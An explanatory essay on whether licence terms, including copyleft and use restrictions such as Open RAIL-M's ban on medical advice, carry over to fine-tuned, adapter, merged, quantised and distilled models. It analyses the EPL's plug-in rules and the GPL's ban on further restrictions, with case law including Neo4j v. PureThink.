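# Copyleft and the Licence Terms of Fine-Tuned, Adapted and Distilled AI Models

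## Model licences and the ways one model descends from another

AI developers often publish trained models for anyone to download, under a licence that sets out what recipients may do with them. Some of these licences forbid particular uses, such as harassment, impersonation or medical advice. If a company downloads a language model whose licence forbids its use for medical advice, trains it further on Portuguese customer-service conversations and publishes the result under a new name, must it impose the same ban on users of the new model?

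Open-source programmers faced a similar question in the 1980s and answered it with copyleft, which requires anyone who passes on a modified version of a program to pass on its licence too. What counts as a modified version depends on copyright law's idea of a derivative work, a new work based on an older one. That idea suits a program whose source code has been edited, but it suits models less well because developers make one model from another in several ways, some of which involve no copying.

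A base model is a released model from which others start. A descendant is any model made from it, whether by changing its weights or by training another model on its outputs. Calling a model a descendant implies nothing about its legal status. As TechTarget's *A legal minefield* observes, many people call any model the public can download "open-weight", whatever its licence. This is the ordinary sense, but the G7's digital ministers proposed a narrower one in 2026. In their scheme, as the analyst firm RedMonk describes it, a model counts as "open weights" only if it has an approved open-source licence, and a downloadable model on other terms is "weights available".

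### What each kind of descendant copies

A language model consists of a fixed series of calculations and a large collection of numbers, called its weights or parameters. The calculations turn a text into numbers, combine these with the weights in layer after layer, and produce a probability for each possible next word. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A developer who releases a model is mainly releasing a file of the trained weights. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that such a file looks like "a stream of data with a bunch of commas in it". OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights, which fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each.

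Full fine-tuning starts from an exact copy of the base model and continues training it, which can alter every number in the copy. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a move from the base weights Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where the change ΔΦ contains as many numbers as the original. The published file is as large as the base model's, and nobody can separate it into a copied part and a learned part, since each number is the sum of both. The changes are usually small, according to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026). Some developers train only a few layers and leave the rest unchanged, in which case most of the file is a verbatim copy.

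An adapter is stored separately from the base model's weights. Hu and colleagues introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), now the most common kind. The developer freezes the base weights and trains a small set of extra weights, whose effect is added to that of the base weights whenever the model runs. In one configuration for GPT-3, the extra weights took up 35 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of the size of the full model. The adapter file contains none of the base model's weights, but it is useless without the 350-gigabyte base model, because it is a set of corrections fitted to that model during training.

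A developer can easily undo this separation by adding the adapter to the base weights and saving the sum as one ordinary model file. Thinking Machines, an AI company, provides a library function for this, *tinker_cookbook.weights.build_hf_model*, which takes a base model and an adapter and returns a complete model. The same training run can therefore be released either as a complete model that includes the whole base model or as an adapter that includes none of it.

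Merging combines several models into one without further training. The simplest method is to average their weights. If two fine-tunes of a base model θ₀ have weights θ₀ + Δ₁ and θ₀ + Δ₂, their average is θ₀ + ½(Δ₁ + Δ₂), which keeps the base model's weights in full and halves each fine-tune's changes. Fine-tunes of the same base are also the easiest models to merge. Two networks that started from different random weights may do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so averaging them can mix unrelated parts; fine-tunes of one base keep the order they began with, as Song and Zheng explain. A merged model has at least two immediate parents, and each may have its own licence.

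Quantisation changes only how precisely a computer stores the weights. Developers commonly release models at sixteen bits per weight, and other people re-encode them at four, which leaves sixteen possible values for each weight and lets the model run on much smaller machines. *any4* (Elhoushi and Johnson, 2025) fits those sixteen values to the model and keeps them in a lookup table. A single well-chosen text sample was enough to calibrate the method, whereas most others use hundreds. A quantised model is therefore a nearly pure copy of the original, with less precise weights and almost nothing newly learned.

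Many people first encounter an open-weight model in quantised form. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Among the most popular models there, quantised ones accounted for 12.2% of downloads in 2025, those made with LoRA and similar parameter-efficient methods for 8.8%, and merges for 1.3%.

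In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. If the teacher's owner sells only access to its answers, the student can learn only from text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as the "black-box" case. With an open-weight teacher, the developer can also train the student to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each next word, or the intermediate values inside its layers. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *KDFP*, did both, with a teacher of 2.8 billion parameters and a student of 1.4 billion that already had its own trained weights. The two models' internal values did not correspond directly, so the researchers had to train an additional matrix to translate between them. This process used the teacher to adjust the student's weights but copied none of the teacher's weights into the student.

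Distillation can still involve copying weights. Some earlier methods that Swift and Psounis review create the student by removing layers from the teacher, so that it can start with the teacher's weights. If the student starts from the trained weights of a third model, it is a fine-tune of that model as well as an imitation of the teacher. It then descends from both models, and its developer may have two sets of licence terms to reconcile.

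Outsiders may find it hard to detect distillation. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation lists four relations that an uploaded model can have to a base model (fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantised version), but has no entry for a teacher model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the documentation of 500 heavily downloaded models and concluded that developers rarely disclose such influences in any standard way.

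### Licences, copyleft and flow-down clauses

Copyright gives an author control over copying, adapting and distributing a work. A copyright licence is the owner's permission to do some of these things, usually on conditions. It is unclear whether copyright protects model weights, because copyright requires a human author and Chae and colleagues note that there is no settled precedent on weights.

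*Title 17* of the U.S. Code defines a derivative work as "a work based upon one or more preexisting works". Examples include translations, musical arrangements, film versions and abridgments, but the definition also covers other ways of recasting or adapting a work. Making a derivative work requires the copyright owner's permission. Someone with that permission gains a copyright only in the new material. The copyright in the older material is unchanged, so a translator, for example, cannot give away the novelist's rights.

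If weights are a protected work, a fine-tune resembles a revised edition, and a quantised model resembles a reproduction at lower precision. An adapter on its own is like a list of corrections published without the book. A student model trained only on its teacher's text is harder to classify, since it may share no weights with the teacher and may have a different architecture.

All open-source licences let recipients use, study, change and redistribute a program for any purpose, and nearly all require them to keep certain notices, as *What Every User of Open Source Software Needs to Know About License Types* explains. A permissive licence, such as the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, requires little else and lets recipients release their own versions on other terms. A copyleft licence removes that last permission, and anyone who redistributes the software, changed or unchanged, "must pass along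 the freedom to further copy and change it", according to the GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?*. The project worried that without this condition, a company could improve a free program and sell the result as a closed one, and its customers would never have the freedom that the first author meant them to have.

The Open Source Initiative's *Permissive and Copyleft Are Not Antonyms* argues against treating the two as opposites and recommends talking about reciprocity instead. The advice is useful for models because calling a licence "restrictive" could mean either that it requires sharing on the same terms or that it limits what people may do with the model.

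That second kind of term is a use restriction. An approved open-source licence cannot contain one, because the Open Source Definition rules out discrimination against fields of endeavour. Developers who want to forbid fraud or automated legal decisions therefore have to write their own licence or use a specialised one. To extend the ban to later models, they add a flow-down clause, which requires anyone who passes on the model or a descendant to impose the same term on the next recipient. This resembles copyleft, except that it preserves a prohibition instead of a freedom.

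### A chain of three

BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration on large language models, wrote a licence of this type, the Open RAIL-M, for use with any model. An attachment lists the forbidden uses, which include giving medical advice and interpreting medical results. Suppose A releases a model under this licence. B, the company with the Portuguese customer-service data, may fine-tune the model and publish the result under any type of licence that includes the use restrictions, as BigScience confirms in its commentary. B must make these restrictions an "enforceable provision" of whatever agreement governs the fine-tune, notify recipients, mark the files it has changed and hand over a copy of A's licence.

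C, a clinic, downloads the model from B and wants to use it to explain blood-test results to patients. C has never dealt with A, but if B has passed on A's ban as required, B's terms also include that ban for C.

Paragraph 5 of the licence, which imposes the restrictions, ends by requiring licensees to make their own users comply with it too. If B copies the whole paragraph into its terms, C is bound by both the ban and this duty, and must impose both on D. If B copies only the list of forbidden uses, B's terms forbid C from giving medical advice but do not require C to pass the ban on. That requirement then appears only in the accompanying copy of A's licence.

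It is also unclear who could act against the clinic. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a lawyer's commentary, points out that the licence requires B to make the restrictions enforceable but not to enforce them, and does not specify whether A, B or both have the right to do so.

B may also fail to pass on A's terms. On Hugging Face, the uploader can fill in the licence shown on a model's page, and B might enter only "MIT". C would then see a model with no ban attached. A could complain that B broke their agreement, but a contract ordinarily binds only the people who made it, and C never agreed to A's terms. A's better claim against C would rest on copyright in the model, if A has any.

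Real chains run longer than this. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the family of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and found 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, of which five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantised copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own, so almost the whole family descends from those two. If a licence term were left out at either, it would be missing from every later model in that line unless a developer went back to the original licence. The person in B's position may not be a model developer in the usual sense, since Longpre and colleagues attribute over 22% of recent downloads to three organisations that mostly repackage other people's models.

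### Three separate questions

The clinic's case raises three questions, and an answer to one does not supply the others.

1. Does the descendant fall within the licence's definition of what it covers?
2. Do the terms bind the person who made the descendant?
3. Does carrying the terms forward carry any safety forward?

Which models a licence covers depends on its wording, which can be much broader than the statutory definition of a derivative work. BigScience's definition of "Derivatives of the Model" covers modifications and any model made by transferring patterns from the original's weights, activations or outputs so that the new model performs similarly. It expressly includes distillation through synthetic data. B's fine-tune clearly meets this definition, and so does a student model that copied no weights.

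A wide definition does not by itself bind anyone. B took the model from A along with A's licence, but someone who trains a student model on answers that a stranger posted online may never have seen that licence, even though the student fits its definition. Whether A has a claim against that person depends on contract and copyright law.

Safety depends on how the model behaves. If A trained the model to decline medical questions, that tendency lies in the weights, and B's further training may weaken it even if B copies A's terms word for word. A quantised copy uploaded without a licence may keep most of that tendency. BigScience warns developers who adopt the licence that, for an openly released model, the restrictions alone might not prevent misuse.

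## The Eclipse Public License and adapters

An adapter sits in its own file but does little without its base model. It resembles a plug-in, which adds a function to a larger program and cannot run without it. The Eclipse Public License (EPL) has an unusually explicit rule for such additions. The Eclipse Foundation adapted it from an IBM licence for Eclipse, a programming tool that companies extend with plug-ins, many of them closed-source. As Osborne notes in *License Profile*, people often call the EPL a "weak" copyleft licence because its duty to share covers less than that of the GNU General Public License (GPL).

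The Eclipse Foundation wrote the licence for software, so applying it to models requires some assumptions. Suppose a developer releases a language model under the EPL, and another company trains a LoRA adapter for it and wants to sell the adapter on closed terms.

### Additions under EPL 1.0

Anyone who distributes an EPL program must make its source code available under the EPL. The "Program" consists of the original release and every later "Contribution", a term that takes in both changes and additions. The text of the first version, in SPDX's *Eclipse Public License 1.0*, exempts an addition that meets two conditions:

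- it is a separate module of software, distributed in conjunction with the program under its own licence agreement;
- it is not a derivative work of the program.

An addition must meet both conditions. O'Reilly's *Exception to Reciprocity*, a book chapter on the same clause in the IBM licence, says so too and notes that the licence never defines "separate module". EPL 1.0 does not define "derivative work" either, but it is governed by US intellectual property law, so the definition in Title 17 applies.

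The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Public License 1.0 (EPL) Frequently Asked Questions* treats a copy of Eclipse code with a few minor revisions as a derivative work, but not a plug-in that consists entirely of the programmer's own code and adds a function Eclipse lacks. It advises programmers whose work falls between these two cases to ask a lawyer. According to the FAQ, using Eclipse's plug-in APIs, the documented functions that Eclipse offers to other software, does not by itself make a plug-in a derivative work. Linking, which joins separately written pieces of code so that they run together, "might or might not" create a derivative work, depending on the facts. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, takes a stricter view of linking.

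### Why the drafters changed the test

The Foundation discussed a new version on a public mailing list, epl-discuss, for about four years. In *Copyleft provisions are not obvious* (2013), Jim Wright of Oracle proposed abandoning the derivative-work concept, which was "hard enough to pin down that it makes the lawyers nervous". Wright wanted programmers to be able to see for themselves which files the licence covered. A lawyer at IBM replied that a boundary narrower than copyright law would let some derivative works escape the copyleft, while a wider one would restrict people who had never needed the owner's permission. The IBM lawyer preferred to keep the concept and have users treat close cases as derivative works until the courts settled them.

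In *Concrete suggestions for changes to the EPL* (2015), Mike Milinkovich, the Foundation's executive director, reported that relying on an American legal term had caused difficulties, particularly in Europe, and that many people would prefer "file" to "module". A programmer on the list explained that "module" was ambiguous because some languages have several sizes of module, such as the class, the package and the bundle.

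Wright then tested an early draft with awkward cases: a program that needs an Eclipse module to run, one that owes more than 90% of its functionality to Eclipse, and a plug-in that has no use without Eclipse. Milinkovich replied in *Draft changes* (2015) that none of these is a derivative work. In Milinkovich's view, a program is not derivative if its programmers wrote their own code and put it in a separate file that is not based on a copy of EPL code, however much EPL code the program relies on. This is the clearest statement from the licence's steward that dependence does not matter, but it comes from an email, and a court would have to start from the licence.

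The drafters settled on the defined term "Modified Works" and at first used it to state both what recipients could make and what they had to share. *Next Round of Proposed Revisions to the EPL* (2016) records a problem that the lawyer Till Jaeger saw with this. Copyright forbids adaptations that the owner has not permitted, and courts in many countries read permissions narrowly. If the licence allowed only Modified Works, and the definition left out certain plug-ins to exempt them from the copyleft, the licence might not permit those plug-ins at all.

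The final text therefore lets recipients prepare "Derivative Works", defined much as in American law, but applies the copyleft only to "Modified Works". Lawyers at CA Technologies found the two terms confusing. Milinkovich explained in *Questions Regarding Derivative Work Definitions, Etc* (2017) that the narrower term was meant to "carefully delineate the scope of the copyleft", while the broader one let the drafters remove the reference to New York law.

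The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Public License*, version 2.0, defines a Modified Work as one that results from adding to, deleting from or modifying the program's contents, including any new source file that contains any of those contents. The definition excludes a work if all it takes from the program is material such as interfaces, declarations, classes or files, and if it needs that material only to link to the program, bind to it by name or subclass it.

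This exclusion is useful because even an independent plug-in can contain a little of Eclipse. A programmer who wants to call a function in Eclipse may have to repeat its declaration, a line giving the function's name and the kinds of input it takes. Binding by name means finding a function by its name instead of copying it. Subclassing means defining a new class of object that inherits the behaviour of an existing one and changes part of it. Milinkovich's slides, *Eclipse Public License v2.0 Overview & Discussion* (2017), call the exclusion of subclassing a "community norm".

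Earlier drafts also excluded works that "remain separable" from the program, as an alternative to linking or subclassing. Jim Wright proposed making separability a requirement, so that the copyleft would still cover a subclass that could not be separated from the program. Wright also asked what "separable" meant, and the word does not appear in the final version. Another participant asked whether linking, binding and subclassing covered every programming language. The drafters replied, in *EPLv2 Current Draft* (2017), that they could not think of anything to add.

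### How an adapter changes a model

A layer of a language model takes a list of numbers, x, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights, W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds a second calculation alongside it, as Hu and colleagues set out:

h = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, which the developer chooses and keeps small. (A fixed scaling factor also multiplies BAx, but the developer can fold it into B.) The result is the same as if the layer had used a single new matrix:

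W′ = W + BA

A matrix W with 4096 rows and 4096 columns contains 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 numbers. In an adapter of rank 16, B and A each contain 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so the adapter has 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many as W. The product BA is a full 4096 by 4096 matrix, so adding it to W can change every entry in W.

At the start of training, A contains random numbers and B contains only zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly like the base model. For each training example, the computer calculates g, a list of numbers that shows how the error would change if the layer's output h changed slightly. The training program then adjusts B in proportion to g(Ax)ᵀ and A in proportion to Bᵀgxᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns.

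The base model's weights enter these formulas in two places. The input x comes from the earlier layers of the base model, and g comes from tracing the error back through the later ones. So every number in the finished adapter depends on the base weights, even though training has copied none of them into it. Nobody could work out W from B and A alone, but someone who also has the merged matrix W′ can recover W by subtracting BA. Hu and colleagues suggest this subtraction as a quick way to switch a running model from one task to another.

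### Three ways to release the same adapter

A company that has trained the adapter can publish it alone, ship it alongside the base weights, or merge the two. The user ends up with the same model in each case, apart from small rounding differences, but the EPL treats the three options differently.

| Release | Numbers stored for the example matrix | EPL 1.0 | EPL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter alone | 131,072 | Outside, unless it is a derivative work | Probably outside |
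| Adapter beside the base weights | 131,072 and 16,777,216, in separate files | Base weights inside; adapter outside, unless it is a derivative work | Base weights inside; adapter probably outside |
| Adapter merged into the base weights | 16,777,216 | Inside | Inside |

The merged model is the easy case because it is a changed copy of the program, with no separate module. Under EPL 2.0 it results from modifying the program's contents, so the company must offer the merged weights under the EPL, provided that weights count as part of a "Program". Whether they do is doubtful under EPL 1.0, which defines the original contribution as "code and documentation", and a file of trained numbers is not obviously either. Version 2.0 uses the broader word "content". It also defines source code as the form preferred for making modifications, which suits weights fairly well because developers who adapt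 a model usually start from its weights.

Shipping the adapter beside the base weights fits EPL 1.0's separate-module condition, because the adapter is in its own file and the company can license it separately. The company must still supply the base weights on EPL terms. When the model runs in this form, the computer can calculate Wx and BAx separately and add the results, so it doesn't need to create the altered matrix W′.

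An adapter published alone is not distributed "in conjunction with" the program, so on a strict reading it fails the separate-module condition and gets no exemption. The better reading is that it needs no exemption, because EPL 1.0 places its duties on a "Contributor", someone who distributes the program, and this company distributes only its own file. That argument fails if the adapter is a derivative work, because the company would then need permission to distribute it, and that permission comes from the EPL. According to Milinkovich's account in the 2016 discussion, EPL 1.0 requires every derivative work to carry its terms.

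Under EPL 2.0 the company can look at what is in the file instead of asking whether the adapter is a derivative work. The definition of Modified Works concerns additions to the program's contents, and an unmerged adapter leaves those contents as they were, even though BA is literally an addition to W. If changing how a program behaves from a separate file were enough, most plug-ins would be Modified Works, which is the opposite of what the drafters wanted. The company does not need the exclusion for linking and subclassing either, because that exclusion protects files that repeat some of the program, and the adapter repeats nothing except perhaps the names of the layers it attaches to.

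A small change in the training method can change the answer. Hu and colleagues mention that a developer may train the model's biases, which are single numbers added to a layer's output, along with the LoRA matrices. An adapter file that includes these biases contains altered versions of some of the base model's numbers, and EPL 2.0 sets no minimum on how much of the original a file must contain for the licence to apply.

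A company could also use the separate-file rule for a full fine-tune. After altering all 16,777,216 numbers in W, it could publish only the difference, W′ − W, and let users add this to their own copy of the base model. The file would be as large as the original matrix but contain none of it, whereas a source code patch usually includes the lines it replaces and so contains some of the original program. EPL 2.0's test is easy to apply, but a company can often keep its changes closed by choosing how to package them.

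### How far the plug-in comparison holds

One argument for treating an adapter as a plug-in is that its file contains only numbers that the company's own training produced. The base model stays unchanged, and many adapters can share one copy of it. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would take about 354 gigabytes with LoRA, compared with 35 terabytes as full copies.

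A subclass resembles an adapter more closely than an ordinary plug-in does. It often runs the parent class's version of a function and then adds something to the answer. In the formula h = Wx + BAx, the adapter likewise adds BAx to the original layer's output, Wx. EPL 2.0 expressly excludes subclasses from its copyleft, even though Wright recognised in messages from 2016 that a court might find some of them to be derivative works.

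The comparison is weaker in other respects. Eclipse's developers document the functions that plug-ins may call, so a programmer can write a plug-in without studying the code behind them. A model's developer may publish the size and position of each matrix, but nobody specifies what the 2,000th number in a layer's output means or promises that it will mean the same in the next release. An adapter would load into another model with matrices of the same size, but there would be little reason to expect it to do anything useful.

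Milinkovich's test also assumes that a programmer "wrote" the separate file, whereas a program calculates an adapter's numbers with the base model's help. The Foundation's FAQ considers a similar case, in which some Eclipse tools generate applications that include code from the tools' templates. The Foundation could give "no clear answer" on whether the EPL covers such an application. It could only list arguments against coverage: the template code may be purely functional, it may be a tiny part of the whole, or the user may have rewritten most of it. The argument against coverage is stronger for an adapter than for a generated application, because an adapter contains no template code.

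The lack of a documented interface probably matters less than it seems. In software, an interface is legally useful because it lets a programmer build on a program without copying its internal code. LoRA training also avoids that copying, but in a different way. Adapters do lack the long commercial practice behind the plug-in rule. Milinkovich defended that rule in 2015 partly on the ground that hundreds of companies were already selling products in reliance on it.

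### Dependence in the American cases

EPL 1.0 leaves the rest to copyright law, and American courts have considered products that were useless without someone else's work. In *Lewis Galoob Toys, Inc. v. Nintendo of America, Inc.* (1992), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled on the Game Genie, a device that fitted between a game cartridge and a Nintendo console. The device could block a value sent by the cartridge, such as the number of lives a character had, and send the console a different one. It altered up to three features of a game at a time and did not change the data in the cartridge.

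Nintendo argued that the altered game on the screen was a derivative work. Judge Farris, writing for the court, held that a derivative work must incorporate the protected work in some "concrete or permanent form", and the Game Genie did not. Being "useless by itself" counted in its favour, because customers still had to buy Nintendo's cartridges. Farris distinguished an earlier case, *Midway v. Artic*, about a chip that speeded up an arcade game, because the maker of that chip had copied much of the original chip and customers used the new one in its place.

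A separate adapter is much like the Game Genie. It changes the result of a calculation while the model runs, without altering the stored weights or creating a substitute for them. A merged model is closer to the speeded-up chip, because it contains most of the original model and users can download it instead of the original.

The same court reached a different result in *Micro Star v. FormGen Inc.* (1998), which the base model's owner would rely on. FormGen and its partners owned Duke Nukem 3D, a shooting game that came with a tool for building new levels. Micro Star collected 300 levels that players had made and sold them on a CD. Each level was a MAP file, which contained instructions specifying which images the game should place where. The images stayed in the game's art library. Micro Star argued that its files copied nothing, and the trial court, relying on *Galoob*, had accepted that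 they were not derivative works.

Judge Kozinski's opinion reversed that decision and ordered a preliminary injunction. The MAP files described each level's display in exact detail, and Kozinski reasoned that such a description is a permanent form, just as sheet music is for a melody. Micro Star had taken the story of Duke Nukem, and the new levels were unauthorised sequels. A book about the character would also have infringed, even without pictures.

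The owner of a base model could similarly argue that an adapter is an exact description of a modified model. Given W, the adapter specifies every number in W′, much as a MAP file specifies every image on the screen once the art library is present. This is the best argument for calling the adapter a derivative work, but it omits a step in Kozinski's reasoning, which is that the MAP files themselves contained a story that belonged to FormGen. To extend the decision to adapters, a court would have to find in B and A some protected expression that belongs to the base model's developer, and a list of adjustments to W does not reveal what W contained.

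Kozinski gave dependence some weight. In a footnote, he observed that the MAP files worked only with Duke Nukem 3D, and that if another game could use them to tell a story about a mousy man fighting saltshakers, the files would not incorporate FormGen's expression. Dependence on the game therefore helped to show whose story the files told, but they still had to tell a story.

The Ninth Circuit addressed the point more directly in *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2024). Rimini sold support for Oracle's business software and wrote programs that worked only with it. The court held that this alone did not make Rimini's programs derivative works. To be derivative, they had to incorporate Oracle's protected expression, whether by literal copying or otherwise. On that approach, an adapter is not a derivative work merely because it depends on its base model.

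None of these decisions concerned trained weights, and courts outside the Ninth Circuit do not have to follow them. The company with the adapter would have a good but not certain defence under EPL 1.0. Its position would be stronger under EPL 2.0, at least while it kept the adapter separate and trained none of the base model's weights.

*Micro Star* also shows what could follow if a court found that an adapter was a derivative work. FormGen had allowed players to share their levels only if they offered them free. The parties disputed whether that condition was binding, but Kozinski found that it made no difference, because a valid condition prohibited Micro Star's sales and an invalid one left it with no written licence. The adapter company would face the same difficulty if it tried to reject the EPL's terms while relying on the EPL for permission. A developer who wants separate adapters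 to inherit a model's terms would do better to mention adapters in the licence, as some later model licences do.

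## The GNU GPL and the ban on further restrictions

The Eclipse Public License lets people choose their own terms for a separate addition. The GPL also limits the terms that people may attach to the program itself. This is a problem for developers who want to release a model under the GPL but forbid harmful uses.

### What people may add to the GPL

Suppose A releases a program under version 2 of the GPL, and B improves it and passes it to C. Under section 6, C automatically receives a licence from A to copy, change and redistribute A's program on the GPL's terms. B may not impose "any further restrictions" on those rights. If B tells C not to sell copies, C still has the full permission that A granted.

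The ban on further restrictions binds B but not A, the original licensor. Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free-software projects, describes the resulting problem in *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware* (2026). Authors would release software with a complete copy of GPLv2 and a separate notice forbidding commercial use. Recipients could not tell which to follow, and Kühn thinks they had to assume the stricter one. According to Kühn's *An Erroneous Preliminary Injunction Granted in Neo4j v. PureThink* (2022), some companies profited from the confusion by looking for businesses that had relied on the GPL text and missed the notice, then selling them a commercial licence.

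Section 7 of version 3, published in 2007, deals with such notices. It lets people add six kinds of restrictive term to material they contribute. These terms may disclaim warranties in different words, require others to keep legal notices and author credits, forbid misrepresenting where the material came from, limit the use of authors' names in publicity, withhold trademark rights, or make distributors who offer customers extra guarantees cover any cost this causes the authors. Any other restrictive term is a "further restriction", which section 10 forbids licensees to impose. If the program came with a notice placing it under the GPL together with a further restriction, the recipient "may remove that term" under section 7. The Affero GPL (AGPL), a variant for software that people use over a network, contains the same provisions.

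### Why a ban on harmful uses counts

None of the six permitted categories concerns what a recipient does with the program. A ban on giving medical advice is not a disclaimer, a credit or a trademark notice, so it is a further restriction. It also conflicts with the freedom to run the software for any purpose, which the Software Freedom Conservancy (2025) explained in a court brief is one of the four freedoms that the GPL licences guarantee.

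The GPL's ban on further restrictions applies even to restrictions added for good motives. Siewicz (2023), writing for the Free Software Foundation (FSF) in *Protecting free software against confusing additional restrictions*, says the FSF's drafters already knew of GPLv2 releases with added language prohibiting certain uses, and wanted users to be able to remove it. Their main worry was bans on commercial use. In drafting notes quoted in a press release (Free Software Foundation, 2025), they also object to added conditions that are "not fundamentally unethical", because these leave licensees unsure of their rights.

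The Open Source Definition, the list of criteria that the Open Source Initiative uses to decide whether to approve a licence, leads to the same result. Its sixth criterion rules out any licence that stops people from using a program in a particular field of endeavour, and gives business and genetic research as examples. A licence that bars the use of a model in medicine or law enforcement fails this test, even if there are good reasons for the restriction.

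Failing to meet the open source definition has milder consequences than breaking the GPL. A developer who adds a use restriction to the MIT licence for their own model breaks no promise to anyone, but can no longer expect others to call the model open source. Someone who adds the same restriction to another developer's GPL model breaks the licence that permits them to distribute it.

### Permissions and prohibitions

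BigScience's Open RAIL-M, the licence in the earlier clinic example, requires redistributors to pass on its terms, as copyleft does. Copyleft stops redistributors from closing the program so that recipients may still use and change it, whereas the Open RAIL-M binds redistributors so that its ban on certain uses still applies to recipients.

The two conditions therefore conflict when both apply to one model. Suppose B averages the weights of a GPL model and an OpenRAIL-M model. OpenRAIL-M requires B to impose its list of forbidden uses on the next recipient, but the GPL prohibits B from doing so. B can run the merged model privately but cannot publish it without breaking one of the licences. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!*, likewise conclude that the use restrictions in OpenRAIL-M licences make them incompatible with GPLv3.

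Permissions are also easier to preserve along a chain than prohibitions, because the people at the end of the chain want them. If B leaves out the GPL, C has a reason to look for A's original release and rely on it. A clinic has no such reason to look for a ban on medical advice that B left out, so A would have to find the clinic, which it may not know exists.

A use restriction also has to bind people who use software without distributing it, and copyleft places few duties on them. The GPL's main duties begin when someone distributes the program, so a company that modifies it for internal use does not have to release the modified source code. A ban on surveillance would achieve little if it applied only to people who distributed the surveillance software.

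### *Neo4j v. PureThink*

The best-known case on the removal clause concerned Neo4j's database software, which stores information as a network of linked records. Neo4j, an American company whose Swedish subsidiary owns the copyright, offered the Enterprise Edition under two licences, a paid commercial one and the free AGPLv3. In May 2018 it replaced the free licence for version 3.4 with the text of the AGPLv3 plus the Commons Clause, a short addition that prohibited resale and some paid support services. In November it released version 3.5 under a commercial licence only.

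John Mark Suhy ran PureThink, a consulting firm that had sold Neo4j's commercial edition to US government agencies. Neo4j ended the partnership in July 2017 because it objected to his promoting the free edition and selling consulting services around it. Suhy and others then formed the Graph Foundation, which took the version 3.4 code, replaced its licence with the plain AGPLv3 and released the result as ONgDB. A later release contained at least 182 files that Neo4j had published only with the Commons Clause, in a test version of 3.5. By December 2020 people had downloaded ONgDB more than 14,000 times, according to the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2021) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

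The court considered the removal clause in a dispute about advertising. Suhy's companies had described ONgDB as a "free and open source" version of Neo4j's product, and Neo4j sued for false advertising as well as trademark infringement. Both sides agreed that the truth of the description depended on whether section 7 allowed Suhy to remove the Commons Clause. The court ruled that it did not, so the description was false. In *The Open Source Initiative Did Not Win Neo4j v. PureThink* (2022), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell pointed out how odd it was that the court had itself called the version with the Commons Clause open source, yet found the claim false because Suhy had removed a restriction.

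The court's reasoning, which the Open Source Initiative's *User beware* reproduces, starts from the AGPL's definition of "you" as the licensee. The court read sections 7 and 10 as stopping licensees from adding restrictions but leaving the licensor free to add them. That is a natural reading of section 10's ban, which begins "You may not impose". It fits the removal clause less well, because that clause gives a power to "you", and Suhy was a licensee. To deny Suhy that power, the court had to read "further restriction" as covering only terms that a licensee had added.

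The text gives some support for this, because section 7 describes the terms it does not permit as further restrictions "within the meaning of section 10", and section 10 addresses only licensees. The court also relied on a copyright owner's general right to license its work as it chooses. But the dispute was about the meaning of a clause Neo4j had chosen to include, which allowed recipients to remove some of its terms, and not about Neo4j's right to choose those terms.

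Suhy's side appealed against a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that, among other things, barred them from saying it was lawful to remove the Commons Clause. In 2022 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the order. In a short ruling, which Mitchell quotes, the court accepted that section 7 lets a recipient remove only restrictions "added by an upstream licensee". The ruling is unpublished, so it is not a precedent. Kühn also notes that appeals courts defer more to the trial judge on a preliminary injunction than on a final judgment.

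The trial judge, Edward Davila, nevertheless treated the point as settled within the case. In *Neo4j, Inc. v. PureThink, LLC et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023), he excluded Kühn's expert report for Suhy and ruled for Neo4j on a further claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The Act forbids people to remove copyright information, including terms of use, when they know or should know that doing so will help someone infringe. Davila held that replacing the licence with the plain AGPL counted as removal. Someone who deletes a restriction in the mistaken belief that section 7 allows it may therefore be liable for the deletion.

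### The second appeal

Suhy appealed again, in case No. 24-5538. The Software Freedom Conservancy submitted a brief in January 2025 arguing that the removal clause applies to any further restriction, whoever added it. The clause covers the program "as you received it", and a recipient may have received it directly from the licensor. The Conservancy read section 7's reference to section 10 as adopting the meaning of "further restriction" but not section 10's limit to licensees.

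Its most useful argument was that Davila's reading left the removal clause without any effect. Section 10 already forbids licensees to add restrictions, so any they add are void, and recipients would not need a right to remove them. On the Conservancy's reading, a licensor may add a restriction, which stays valid until a recipient chooses to remove it, so both sections have some effect. The argument is good but not conclusive, because a void restriction can still confuse people while it remains in the files, and a narrow removal clause would give recipients clear permission to delete it.

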